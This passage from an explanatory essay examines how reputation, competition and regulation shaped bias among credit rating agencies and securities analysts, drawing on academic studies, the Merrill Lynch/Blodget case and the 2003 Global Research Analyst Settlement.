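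Official approval still matters. The SEC noted in its 2025 report that the law does not let it regulate the substance of ratings, and that users must judge their quality themselves. Yet state insurance regulators have accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC without testing their quality further, and the NAIC acknowledged in 2024 that this could lead to "blind reliance". Egan-Jones lost its approval to rate government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that when the agency applied to regain that approval, the SEC questioned whether it had adequate financial and managerial resources. After the SEC's decision that August, Egan-Jones published what it called its "path to registration".

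Investors' own rules can have the same effect. Open Banker, in an article arguing for reform, reports that CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes. A manager under those rules can't use a smaller agency's rating, however good it is.

### Why better newcomers struggle

Regulation can't be the only obstacle to new agencies, because Moody's and S&P dominated the market long before 1975. Jeon and Lovo (2012), in *Reputation as an Entry Barrier in the Credit Rating Industry*, also note that few firms applied for official status, although Moody's was earning a yearly profit equal to 41 per cent of its assets in the late 1990s. In their model, the established agency's reputation keeps rivals out even if some of them are better.

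Suppose the established agency judges 80 per cent of projects correctly, while half of newcomers would judge 95 per cent correctly and the other half 55 per cent. Nobody, including the newcomers, knows which are which. An untested newcomer therefore has an expected accuracy of 75 per cent, so issuers prefer the established agency. One honest good rating that turned out to be right would raise the newcomer's expected accuracy to just over 80 per cent, enough to overtake the established agency.

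But the newcomer can't prove itself by rating a project bad. Investors would refuse to finance the project, so nobody would learn whether the rating was right, and the newcomer would stay at 75 per cent. If it must overtake the established agency soon or close, it has nothing to lose by calling every project good. Investors understand this and ignore its ratings, so even a correct one doesn't improve its reputation.

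The barrier holds only if investors trust the established agency to be sincere and agencies can't charge more for bad ratings than for good ones. A higher fee for bad ratings would make up for the reputation a newcomer can't gain from them. The first condition could help explain why DBRS and KBRA grew in structured finance and not in government debt, since the mortgage collapse gave investors reason to doubt the large agencies' sincerity only in structured finance.

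### Who pays or who relies?

Cole and Cooley trust reputation to keep ratings sound and blame regulation for distorting them. In their 2023 paper, they argue that there are problems whether investors or issuers pay for ratings. Investors buy too little information because they can't stop others from using it. Issuers buy too much because they can hide ratings they dislike, but the issuer-pays system would be efficient if they had to publish every rating. Regulation can distort ratings under either system, since investors trying to get around a capital rule will also pay for inflated ratings.

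Cooley is a former member of S&P's board of managers and, according to an editor's note on the economics website VoxEU, was a consultant to the company. That doesn't affect the mathematics, but it may matter to readers weighing the conclusion. A stronger objection is that regulation can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's when S&P began charging companies in 1974, since the same rules applied to both agencies. Cole and Cooley are more convincing about why agencies survive their failures than about why ratings become inflated.

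### Can market prices expose a bad rating?

In Piccolo and Shapiro's model, a speculator studies a company and trades credit default swaps on it after the agency has published a rating. The resulting prices expose rating errors. Piccolo and Shapiro see such trading as a source of discipline where official supervision has done little.

This could matter most for debt that will probably be repaid. Suppose a bond with an inflated rating has a 5 per cent chance of default, and only default would expose the agency. If the agency would then lose $4.5 million of future business, the expected cost of inflating the rating is $225,000. If swap prices also expose the agency in a fifth of the cases where the bond doesn't default, the chance of exposure rises to 24 per cent and the expected cost to $1.08 million. An agency that would have inflated the rating for an extra $1 million now has reason to refuse.

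Piccolo and Shapiro cite some evidence for this. Badoer and Demiroglu found that downgrades became better predictors of default after a US reporting system called TRACE began publishing the prices of corporate bond trades. Fong and colleagues found that credit ratings became less informative when mergers between brokerage firms reduced the number of share analysts following a company.

Market discipline also weakens somewhat as ratings become more accurate, because speculators profit by finding errors and have less reason to look when there are fewer of them. A law that makes agencies more careful could therefore lead traders to scrutinize them less. For this reason, Piccolo and Shapiro see advantages in policies that make trading more informative, such as publishing prices.

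For reputation to keep agencies honest, they must also lose business when their inaccurate ratings are exposed. During the mortgage boom, buyers doubted the ratings of large issuers' tranches, but those issuers kept hiring the same agencies.

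## Were analysts more favourable to their employers' clients?

No regulator made investors follow analysts' recommendations, so brokerage firms lacked the "regulatory license" that may have protected rating agencies. If reputation keeps advisers honest when clients are free to ignore them, it should have kept analysts honest. Researchers have tested this by comparing affiliated analysts, whose employers do investment-banking work for a company, with other analysts who follow the same kind of company.

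### New shares and the banks that sold them

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and a bank called the lead underwriter helps set the price and finds buyers. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991. The underwriter has just examined the company closely, so its analyst might be the best informed. If so, the shares that analyst recommends should do better than those other analysts recommend.

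US rules kept underwriters' analysts silent for 25 days after an IPO, and other analysts usually waited too. Michaely and Womack looked at buy recommendations made in the first year after an IPO and found 112 from lead underwriters' analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. They measured each share's return against the average for companies of similar size.

| Average return compared with similar-sized companies | Lead underwriter's analyst | Other analysts |
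|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The gap after a year was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after allowing for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation. The gap between the median shares was 15.1 points, so it wasn't caused by a few shares that did very badly.

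A buy recommendation from the underwriter also added little to one from outside analysts. Over the two years from the offering, the 44 companies recommended only by outside analysts beat similar-sized companies by an average of 45 per cent, the 41 recommended by both beat them by 34 per cent, and the 63 recommended only by their own underwriter fell behind them by 18 per cent.

Poor analysts at a few banks could have produced this result, so Michaely and Womack compared recommendations within each bank. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the bank's recommendations did better on other banks' IPOs than on its own. If each bank had been equally likely to do better on either group, 12 or more would have done better on other banks' IPOs about 0.6 per cent of the time. The sample covers only two years, though, and young companies' returns vary widely, so the size of the gap is much less certain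 than its direction.

### Two opinions of the same company

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared analysts' opinions of the same company, whereas Michaely and Womack mostly compared recommendations on different companies. They used 2,400 sales of new shares between 1989 and 1994 by companies that were already listed. Where they could, they paired the lead underwriter's last rating before the sale with an unaffiliated analyst's rating issued within 60 days of it.

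| Rating | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| Buy | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| Hold | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Sell | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Strong sell | 0.2% | 2.8% |

The same analysts hardly differed in their profit forecasts. For a $100 share, underwriters' analysts predicted current-year earnings of $7.04 on average, and unaffiliated analysts predicted $7.09. They forecast annual growth over five years of 21.3 and 20.7 per cent respectively. Lin and McNichols point out that the two groups differed most where investors would find exaggeration hardest to detect.

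The basic condition for honesty predicts this. Suppose a brokerage firm's future business is worth $4.5 million, and a flattering opinion would bring in an extra $1 million of banking fees. If clients would recognise a false profit forecast half of the time, issuing one has an expected cost of $2.25 million, so the firm refuses. If they would recognise a false recommendation only a tenth of the time, the expected cost is $450,000, so the firm issues the recommendation.

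Forecasts were also biased in some places. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about clients than about other companies in their forecasts as well as their recommendations.

Unaffiliated analysts are an imperfect benchmark too, since they rated 61 per cent of these companies a buy or strong buy. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, note that a firm with no banking business from a company may still hope to win some. The gap between the two groups' ratings therefore probably understates the total effect of banking on research.

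Ratings were even more lopsided at the peak of the Internet boom. Henry Blodget led the Internet analysts at the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, almost all the shares he covered in 1999 and 2000 had a 1 or a 2, and he gave no Internet share a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and the end of 2001. A junior colleague told a banking client that "we don't cover anything below a 3".

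During the boom, defenders of the analysts argued that most ratings should be buys when most shares are rising, as Knowledge at Wharton recalled in 2002. Merrill's definitions lend this some support, because a rating of 1 meant an expected gain of more than 20 per cent within a year, regardless of how the market performed. But an expected fall of more than 10 per cent required a 4 or a 5, and Blodget used neither while Internet shares collapsed.

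### Could the optimism have been honest?

A bank might work only for companies it already likes. An analyst at Salomon, another investment bank, said in 1997 that he had turned down two deals for every one the bank had done in the past year. The SEC said that Merrill's Internet analysts vetoed banking deals when they could not support a favourable rating. But if banks chose well, their clients' shares should have beaten other new shares, and in Michaely and Womack's sample they did worse.

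The banks may have sincerely believed their poor recommendations. Michaely and Womack compare an underwriter's analyst to a parent who thinks their own children are special. An analyst who had helped to sell a share at $18 might honestly think it a bargain at $14. This could explain why underwriters tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which otherwise looks like an attempt to prop up the price.

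Companies also choose their banks, and they may prefer one whose analyst thinks well of them. As in rating shopping, the most favourable of several honest opinions will be too high on average. The same analysts' opinions of other banks' clients would not have this bias, so this explanation also fits the result for the 14 underwriters.

Lin and McNichols tried to separate this kind of selection from deliberate bias. If selection were the whole cause, investors should respond less favourably to every rating from an affiliated analyst than to the same rating from an unaffiliated one. In the year after a share sale, investors responded about equally to both groups' buys and strong buys. But a hold from an unaffiliated analyst lowered the share price by about 0.7 per cent over three days, relative to similar-sized companies, while a hold from the lead underwriter's analyst lowered it by 2.8 per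 cent. Investors evidently thought that affiliated analysts said "hold" when they meant "sell". This is evidence that affiliated analysts deliberately avoided sell ratings, though it shows only what investors believed about them.

An analyst who dislikes a share can also stop writing about it. Lin and McNichols tracked the ratings that both groups issued in the year after a sale. Of 7,024 ratings of hold or better, 152 were followed by a cut to sell or strong sell, while 1,156 ended because the firm discontinued coverage. Some of those firms may have stopped for other reasons. But if analysts often stop covering shares they come to dislike, published ratings can be mostly favourable even though every one is sincere, and an investor who bought on the analyst's advice gets no warning that the analyst's opinion has changed.

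Selective coverage doesn't seem to explain why affiliated analysts were more favourable than others. If they had avoided covering weak clients, unaffiliated analysts should have given lower ratings to the companies that affiliated analysts did not follow than to those they did. Lin and McNichols found no significant difference.

Michaely and Womack also described their results to people in the business and asked whether selection or a conflict of interest better explained them. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The survey was small and measured only opinion, but the bankers had no obvious reason to blame their own trade.

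### What the analysts wrote in private

When a recommended share collapses, its return doesn't show whether the analyst lied or was too optimistic. Private messages can show what the analyst thought at the time. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a Morgan Stanley memo that proposed, as a policy for the whole firm including its analysts, "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". The memo shows that analysts were under pressure, but not whether any of them gave in.

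On April 8, 2002, after a ten-month investigation, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused Merrill's Internet analysts of recommending shares to win favour with the companies (Los Angeles Times, 2002). He released much more specific evidence, internal e-mails in which analysts called shares "horrible" or "a piece of crap" while publicly rating them buy or accumulate. Merrill said the e-mails had been taken out of context (Lawrence Journal-World, *Stock analysts focus of probe*). In May it agreed to pay $100 million and to stop rewarding analysts for winning banking fees (Clendenning, 2002, *Merrill Lynch reaches settlement*).

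The messages about GoTo.com, an Internet advertising company, reveal more than the insults because they trace a rating from first draft to publication. The SEC set them out when it sued Blodget in 2003. Merrill won a banking assignment from GoTo in September 2000 and began preparing research on the company in connection with it. That November, Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion. The analyst saw no reason to own the share and wanted to rate it 3 (neutral) for the coming year and 2 (accumulate) for the longer term. "We are losing people money and I don't like it," the analyst wrote.

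Merrill's research managers also favoured 3-2, but one of the bankers wrote that he didn't think anybody wanted coverage to begin at that rating. He had expected a 3-1, which meant neutral now and buy for the longer term. Blodget published a 3-1 on January 11, 2001.

The rating changed by only one step on the long-term scale, and Blodget's first suggestion had been more generous than the junior analyst's. But the messages show that a banker with an interest in the rating helped set it, and that the analysts thought less of the share than their report implied.

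Later that spring GoTo leaned towards hiring another bank to sell its shares. A Merrill banker complained, and within hours an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade that cited the high share price. Blodget replied with an obscenity about the company. He had thought the shares too expensive for weeks, so the draft probably reflected his real view, but nobody had prepared it while Merrill still hoped to win the business.

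A study of returns would not have detected any of this, because GoTo's shares rose from a little over $10 when the first report came out to $23.43 at the close on May 23. An investor who followed that report, which the SEC called fraudulent, could have doubled their money in less than five months.

The messages come from one group at one firm, and investigators picked them because they were damaging, so they don't show how many of the analysts in Lin and McNichols's data were insincere. They do show that the innocent explanations are incomplete. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003), Blodget privately called InfoSpace a "powder keg", which an analyst who honestly overrated a client would not do. A colleague had described InfoSpace as "very important to us from a banking perspective".

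### Candour for professionals

Blodget was franker with large clients than with the public. On the day he published the GoTo report, an institutional investor asked him what was interesting about the company apart from banking fees, and he answered "nothin". On May 6 he told an institutional client that the share price was "overdone", but Merrill's reports still recommended the stock later that month.

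He also cared about his reputation among institutional investors. In March 1999, when banking was due to take up 85 per cent of his team's week, he warned colleagues that the team's standing might suffer if it spent less than half its time on research and marketing to institutions.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, examined how large and small traders responded to recommendations for shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Large traders bought after a strong buy but sold after a hold, and they discounted favourable ratings more when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders, mostly individuals, bought after buys, did nothing after holds and treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike. Small traders earned below-normal returns as a result, according to Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2004 working paper.

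Professionals who make this allowance also weaken the penalty for bias. Suppose a brokerage firm expects $4.5 million of future business, 85 per cent of it from institutions. Institutions already read "hold" as "sell", so an inflated rating doesn't deceive them and they have no reason to leave. The firm risks only the small investors' 15 per cent, or $675,000, so it would inflate a rating for $1 million even if every small investor were certain to find out.

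In a later study, from 2014, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that some analysts were "speaking in two tongues", giving a company a relatively high recommendation and a relatively low profit forecast on the same day. It would make sense for analysts to save their flattery for the recommendation, which small investors follow, and be careful with the forecast, which professionals use and can soon check.

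But a low forecast may also be a favour, because it lets the company announce that it has beaten expectations. Li and Xing (2019, *The cost of speaking in two tongues*) found that analysts who used this strategy made less accurate forecasts for those companies, but were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion. Professional scrutiny may therefore have prevented only the errors that professionals would object to.

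### How much of the bias did investors allow for?

Investors in new companies discounted underwriters' recommendations very little. In Michaely and Womack's sample, the immediate response to an underwriter's buy recommendation was 1.7 percentage points weaker than the response to an outsider's, a difference of borderline statistical significance. After a year the gap was 18.4 points, more than ten times as large.

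Investors in established companies did better. Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in later returns between the recommendations of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Their estimates are consistent with a gap of about 4 percentage points for strong buys in the first year, but not with one of 18. They also stopped measuring returns when an analyst changed or dropped a rating, at a median of 176 trading days, while Michaely and Womack measured them for the full year. Established companies also have longer records for outsiders to check, which probably helped investors, as it did with corporate bond ratings.

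*Conflict or Credibility* defends conflicted research as good for capital markets, arguing that favourable coverage let banks signal good inside information that securities law made too risky to state outright. The median new company recommended only by its underwriter trailed similar-sized companies by 52 per cent after two years, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. Such a signal is also useful only to investors who know how to interpret it, and the small traders who took buy recommendations literally did not.

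## Does an analyst's own name restrain bias better than the firm's?

A brokerage report carries the names of both the firm and the analyst, and clients can lose faith in either. Merrill Lynch was among the most prestigious banks on Wall Street, and Henry Blodget was its best-known Internet analyst, but neither had enough at stake to keep his research honest.

In principle, an analyst should worry more about their own name than about the firm's. Suppose a flattering report would earn the analyst an extra bonus of $100,000, and clients have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the bias, which would lose the firm $4.5 million of future business. An ordinary employee might bear 1 per cent of that loss, so their expected cost is $4,500. If the analyst is instead a star whose name adds $200,000 a year to their pay, then with a discount factor δ of 0.9, losing that name would cost 0.9 × $200,000/0.1,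 or $1.8 million. The expected cost is then $180,000, and the star refuses to write the report. But if a boom raises the bonus to $300,000, the star writes it too.

### Stars at the big banks

Fang and Yasuda (2009), in *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research*, compared analysts' personal reputations with those of their banks. They measured personal reputation by the "All-American" awards of the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which asks money managers every year to judge analysts' share picks, profit forecasts, reports and service. Their measure for banks was the Carter-Manaster rank, a score from 0 to 9 based on where an underwriter's name appears in the printed announcements of share offerings.

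Analysts with either kind of reputation, personal or bank, made better forecasts overall. But as conflicts of interest grew more severe, unranked analysts at top banks did worse relative to other analysts, while All-Americans at top banks did relatively better. Fang and Yasuda concluded that personal reputation disciplines analysts effectively but bank reputation alone does not.

An earlier draft, Fang and Yasuda (2005), in *Analyst Reputation, Conflict of Interest, and Forecast Accuracy*, gives detailed figures for about 778,000 forecasts of annual profits from 1983 to 2002. It measures each forecast's error as

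|forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share| / book value per share,

where book value is the company's net worth in its accounts. The average error was 4.51 per cent. For a company with a book value of $20 a share, that is a miss of 90 cents. After allowing for the company and for how far ahead the analyst was forecasting, All-Americans came closer by 0.2 percentage points, or 4 cents. Other researchers also found the difference small. One of them told the University of Illinois News Bureau that it was "a little disappointing" not to find a larger gap between stars and ordinary analysts.

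Fang and Yasuda expected pressure from bankers to be greatest at the ten top banks in years when many companies went public, because analysts could then earn the largest bonuses for helping to win deals. The table shows what their estimates imply for years with $10 billion and $50 billion of IPOs, in 1990 dollars.

| Comparison | $10 billion of IPOs | $50 billion of IPOs |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked analysts at top banks, against unranked analysts elsewhere | 0.41 points more accurate | No difference |
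| All-Americans at top banks, against unranked colleagues | 0.68 points less accurate | 0.41 points more accurate |

Fear of losing a reputation can't explain why stars would do worse than their colleagues in quiet years. A few bad years may explain much of that result. In 1990, when few companies went public, the All-Americans' average error at top banks was 8.54 per cent, against 4.52 per cent for unranked analysts. In simple yearly averages, the stars at top banks did better than unranked analysts in all four peak years for IPOs (1986, 1993, 1996 and 1999) and in eight of the other sixteen. That fits the theory, although 1996 was the only peak year when the gap was clearly too large to be chance.

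Top banks do not appear to have hired weaker analysts to cope with the extra work in booms. About 80 per cent of their unranked analysts had been in the same group a year earlier, and this share did not fall in peak years. The newcomers were, if anything, more accurate than the analysts who had stayed.

Other evidence suggests that conflicts may not affect forecasts at all. *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) found that the accuracy and bias of quarterly profit forecasts appeared unrelated to the size of the conflict, measured by how much of each employer's revenue came from investment banking and brokerage.

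Clients can also catch an analyst's errors most easily in forecasts, and Lin and McNichols had found that affiliated analysts' optimism showed mainly in their recommendations. Fang and Yasuda acknowledge that stars may be more careful with forecasts than with recommendations. Blodget and Jack Grubman, the telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, had both been All-Americans before regulators fined them and barred them from the industry for life. Fang and Yasuda regard them as exceptions.

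### Do the awards measure reputation or skill?

If All-Americans are simply better forecasters, their accuracy is weak evidence for the power of reputation. Skill probably explains part of their general advantage, since analysts with smaller past errors were more likely to win the award. But it doesn't easily explain why their advantage at top banks grew in booms, when the pressure on them increased. Skill alone should give them much the same advantage every year, unless it matters more in booms because profits are harder to predict. In that case, their advantage should also have grown at less prestigious banks, and Fang and Yasuda found no sign that it did.

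An award may also protect an analyst from that pressure. Rival banks compete to hire All-Americans, especially repeat winners, so a star can refuse a banker's request with less fear of losing their livelihood. If so, stars are more accurate in booms partly because they are independent, not only because they fear losing their reputation. Both explanations depend on the analyst being able to take the award to another employer, whereas an unranked analyst who leaves loses the bank's prestige.

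The evidence of skill is better for recommendations. Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, calculated the returns from following analysts' recommendations between 1994 and 2009. After allowing for risk, investors who heard the recommendations early could earn up to 0.6 per cent a month more by following All-Americans than by following other analysts. Investors who heard later gained an advantage only from the buy recommendations of top-ranked All-Americans, which earned them 0.3 per cent a month more. The All-Americans' advantage was almost the same before and after they won their awards, so it did not come mainly from fame or from better access to companies.

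Fang and Yasuda cite a dissenting study by Emery and Li, who found that the winners' superior performance did not last and called the rankings largely "popularity contests". The voters' priorities give this view some support. The money managers who vote typically put forecast accuracy and share picking near the bottom of a dozen or so qualities they value in a star, and responsiveness near the top. An analyst can therefore build a reputation partly by answering large clients' calls quickly.

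In 2019, China barred analysts from soliciting votes for the country's star-analyst rankings. *Analyzing the Analysts*, a study of the ban, found that the affected brokerages then spent less on business entertainment, while their analysts visited more companies and wrote more high-quality industry reports. Their reports on individual companies did not improve in the same way. Evidently, analysts had been building their reputations partly by entertaining voters.

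### What employers rewarded

In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik examined whether accuracy or optimism led to better jobs. They tracked about 12,000 American analysts between 1983 and 2000 and recorded moves into and out of the ten brokerage firms with the most All-Americans. In an average year, 2.7 per cent of experienced analysts at other firms moved up to one of the ten, and 7.8 per cent of those at the ten moved down.

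Hong and Kubik compared each analyst's accuracy over three years with that of others who covered the same companies. The most accurate tenth were 41 per cent more likely to move up, and the least accurate tenth about 62 per cent more likely to move down. Hong and Kubik also measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecasts were above the average of the others. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90 per cent more likely to move up and 38 per cent less likely to move down. Optimism therefore improved an analyst's chance of moving up about twice as much as accuracy did.

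Employers were also more forgiving of poor forecasts when they had banking business to protect. If an analyst covered none of the firm's recent IPO clients, ranking in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of moving down by about six percentage points. If those clients made up 5 per cent of the companies the analyst covered, the increase was about four points. The penalty for inaccuracy also fell during the boom, from 8.1 points in 1986–1995 to 4.6 points in 1996–2000.

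Employers punished All-Americans less than other analysts for poor accuracy, which raised their chance of moving down by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the rest. This fits poorly with the view that stars are careful because they have more to lose. Investors may have punished them instead, since Fang and Yasuda cite earlier evidence that less accurate All-Americans tend to lose their awards. The two studies also define stars differently. Hong and Kubik counted only the first team, about 60 analysts a year, while Fang and Yasuda counted about 220 to 380.

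Trading commissions gave brokerage firms a reason to value both optimism and reputation, a conflict Jackson examined in *Trade Generation, Reputation, and Sell-Side Analysts* (2005). *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, 2005) cites an earlier version of his work to support the claim that bullish research and analysts with a reputation for reliable forecasts both bring in trades. Whether a firm protected that reputation would depend on whether it was patient enough to forgo the quick commissions from optimism.

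Later research found that employers did punish some kinds of optimism. According to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, Oya Altınkılıç and her co-authors found that analysts who issued "negligent" reports were less likely to be promoted and more likely to move down. Top banks punished these analysts more than other banks did. A bank's good name may therefore restrain bias indirectly, by giving managers a reason to watch their analysts.

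But Altınkılıç's definition of negligence covers reports that are too bold as well as those that are too optimistic or merely repeat company news. The first analyst to call a popular share overpriced is also being bold. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs if their forecasts strayed from the consensus, even when those forecasts were no less accurate. As in Mariano's model of rating agencies, an adviser who wants to look competent may withhold a useful warning.

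Accuracy can also be a poor measure of independence, since an analyst can forecast well by repeating hints from a company's managers. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts* describes research in which analysts' forecasts became less accurate when they relied less on such guidance. But reputable analysts gained more than their peers from doing this, because investors learned more from their forecasts.

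### Who has to be watching?

Analysts benefit most from a good reputation among the money managers who vote for awards and choose where to send their trades. Ljungqvist and colleagues therefore expected less bias in recommendations on shares that institutions own. They examined recommendations on 6,337 companies between 1994 and 2000, comparing each with the average for the same company at the time.

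Analysts were more favourable about a company when their employer had a larger brokerage business or a banking relationship with that company. But the same analyst was more cautious about shares owned mostly by institutions than about those owned mostly by individuals. This effect appeared stronger where a few large institutions held big stakes. Analysts also forecast more accurately for companies with more institutional owners and reacted faster after bad news about them, usually by downgrading the share.

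Ljungqvist and colleagues found that a bank's reputation also helped restrain bias. Analysts at banks with a large share of underwriting and loyal clients gave less aggressive recommendations. Fang and Yasuda also found that top banks' analysts were more accurate on the whole, but argued that the bank's name stopped restraining bias when the pressure rose. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite an argument that this happened in the mid to late 1990s, when commercial banks entered underwriting and the number of deals soared. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model of rating agencies similarly predicts that reputation restrains agencies less when fees rise only temporarily.

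But professional investors do not always want an unbiased forecast. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* found that analysts with consistent errors were more likely to win awards and less likely to be demoted. Suppose one analyst always forecasts profits three cents too low, while another is two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. The second is more accurate, but a client who knows the first analyst's habit can add three cents and get the right answer every time. The study found that analysts deliberately gave low forecasts to become more consistent, and that they benefited more from this where institutions were more important. An analyst can therefore have an excellent reputation among professionals for forecasts that mislead anyone who takes them literally.

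### Why an extra analyst is different from an extra agency

Competition between analysts seems to reduce bias. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied mergers between brokerage firms, which often left fewer analysts covering a company. Forecasts for those companies then became more optimistic than forecasts for similar companies. Becker and Milbourn reported the opposite for rating agencies, finding that ratings got worse as Fitch grew, but a later test did not confirm this.

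The results can differ because issuers choose their rating agencies, while companies can't stop an analyst from publishing. Suppose each adviser has an even chance of being strict or lenient. With three advisers instead of one, the chance that at least one is strict rises from 1/2 to 7/8, and so does the chance that at least one is lenient. If all three publish, investors will probably see an honest opinion, which also makes the flattering ones look suspicious. But an issuer that needs only one good rating will probably find it.

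Companies still have some power over analysts because they can refuse to talk to unfriendly ones. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts biased their forecasts to get better access to managers' private information, whether or not their firms did any investment banking. Analysts are less of a check when they all depend on the same finance director for information than when they are independent.

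### Rating analysts and their next jobs

A credit rating is the agency's opinion, and a committee votes on it, so the public seldom connects a bad rating with a particular analyst. But analysts may care what the banks and other companies they rate think of them, since those companies may later offer them jobs.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire Moody's analysts whose ratings had been more accurate, so the prospect of a bank job can encourage careful work. But *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who went to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings, compared with other agencies' ratings, before they left. It found no such inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies.

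Both findings make sense if employers want skilled recruits. An analyst who hopes to change jobs has reason to show skill by assessing most companies accurately, but also to be generous to the one that might hire them.

Share analysts who cover banks behave similarly. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* found that their first profit forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a bank that might employ them, while their last was relatively pessimistic, which gave the bank an easier target to beat. They did not do this for banks unlikely to hire them. Analysts who were more biased towards possible employers were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. Investors would have had trouble spotting the conflict in time, because an analyst's job move becomes public only after the favourable forecasts have appeared.

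## Which rules improved matters where reputation had not?

Regulators can make an adviser more honest by removing the extra fee it earns by misreporting or by increasing the loss it expects from doing so. In 2003 American regulators did some of both with securities analysts, and bias fell sharply at the banks they had punished. With rating agencies, Congress relied more on raising the penalty, which did less good. Regulators never implemented the proposals to stop issuers from choosing their own agency.

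### The settlement with the banks

On April 28, 2003, ten large investment firms settled charges that their bankers had improperly influenced research. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), they agreed to pay about $1.4 billion: $875 million in penalties and surrendered profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million. Two more firms settled on similar terms in 2004.

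The Global Research Analyst Settlement also required senior managers to set the research budget without advice from bankers. Bankers could no longer influence an analyst's pay or decide which companies the analyst covered, and analysts could no longer help to win deals or sell them to investors. Firewalls restricted other contact between research and banking. These rules would have kept Merrill's bankers out of the discussion of GoTo.com's rating.

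Other terms gave investors more information for judging the research. Each firm had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets. For five years it also had to offer customers reports from at least three independent research firms.

The industry's self-regulators, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, had introduced their own rules in 2002 for nearly all brokerage firms. These rules also limited bankers' influence over research, but were weaker in some respects. For example, they did not require firms to physically separate their research and investment banking departments.

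### Did recommendations become less biased?

At one point in the boom, analysts issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell. By June 2003 the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1, according to a study cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *Securities Research* (2012). But the decline began in mid-2000, two years before the first new rules, so falling share prices probably explain part of it.

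Comparing affiliated analysts with others is a better test, because both groups faced the same market. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, estimated that before the reforms an underwriting relationship raised the odds of an optimistic rating by 50 per cent. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

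Madureira also found that a "hold" rating from the ten settling firms had come to mean hold. Investors no longer treated it as bad news, though they still seemed to treat other firms' holds that way. This change should have helped the small investors who took ratings literally.

Yet Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations as a whole became less informative. Optimistic ratings became more informative once they were rarer, but neutral and pessimistic ones became less so. Many firms had also cut their scales from five grades to three, so analysts could make fewer distinctions. Some of this loss may be harmless. A sell rating in 2000 was so unusual that it was news in itself, and professionals already knew how to interpret a hold.

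The clearest evidence on the settlement comes from comparing the 12 banks that signed it with those that did not. Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes a study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that made this comparison for 1998 to 2009. They measured each recommendation against the median for the same share, and counted an analyst as affiliated if the bank had sold the company's shares or debt or advised it on a merger. At the 12 banks, affiliated analysts' bias fell by as much as 81 per cent after the settlement and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at other banks, although the industry-wide rules applied to them too.

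At the 12 banks, the remaining bias came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased. Larocque and her co-authors take this as a sign that the punished banks had changed their culture, hiring or training.

These banks had accepted stricter terms, but regulators had also investigated them, fined them and made their conduct public. The study can't separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the enforcement. Larocque attributes the improvement to the higher expected cost of bias, and Madureira notes that regulators could cite the documented misconduct against any firm that repeated it. Some of that cost may have been damage to the banks' reputations, since investigators had shown clients misconduct they could not have discovered themselves.

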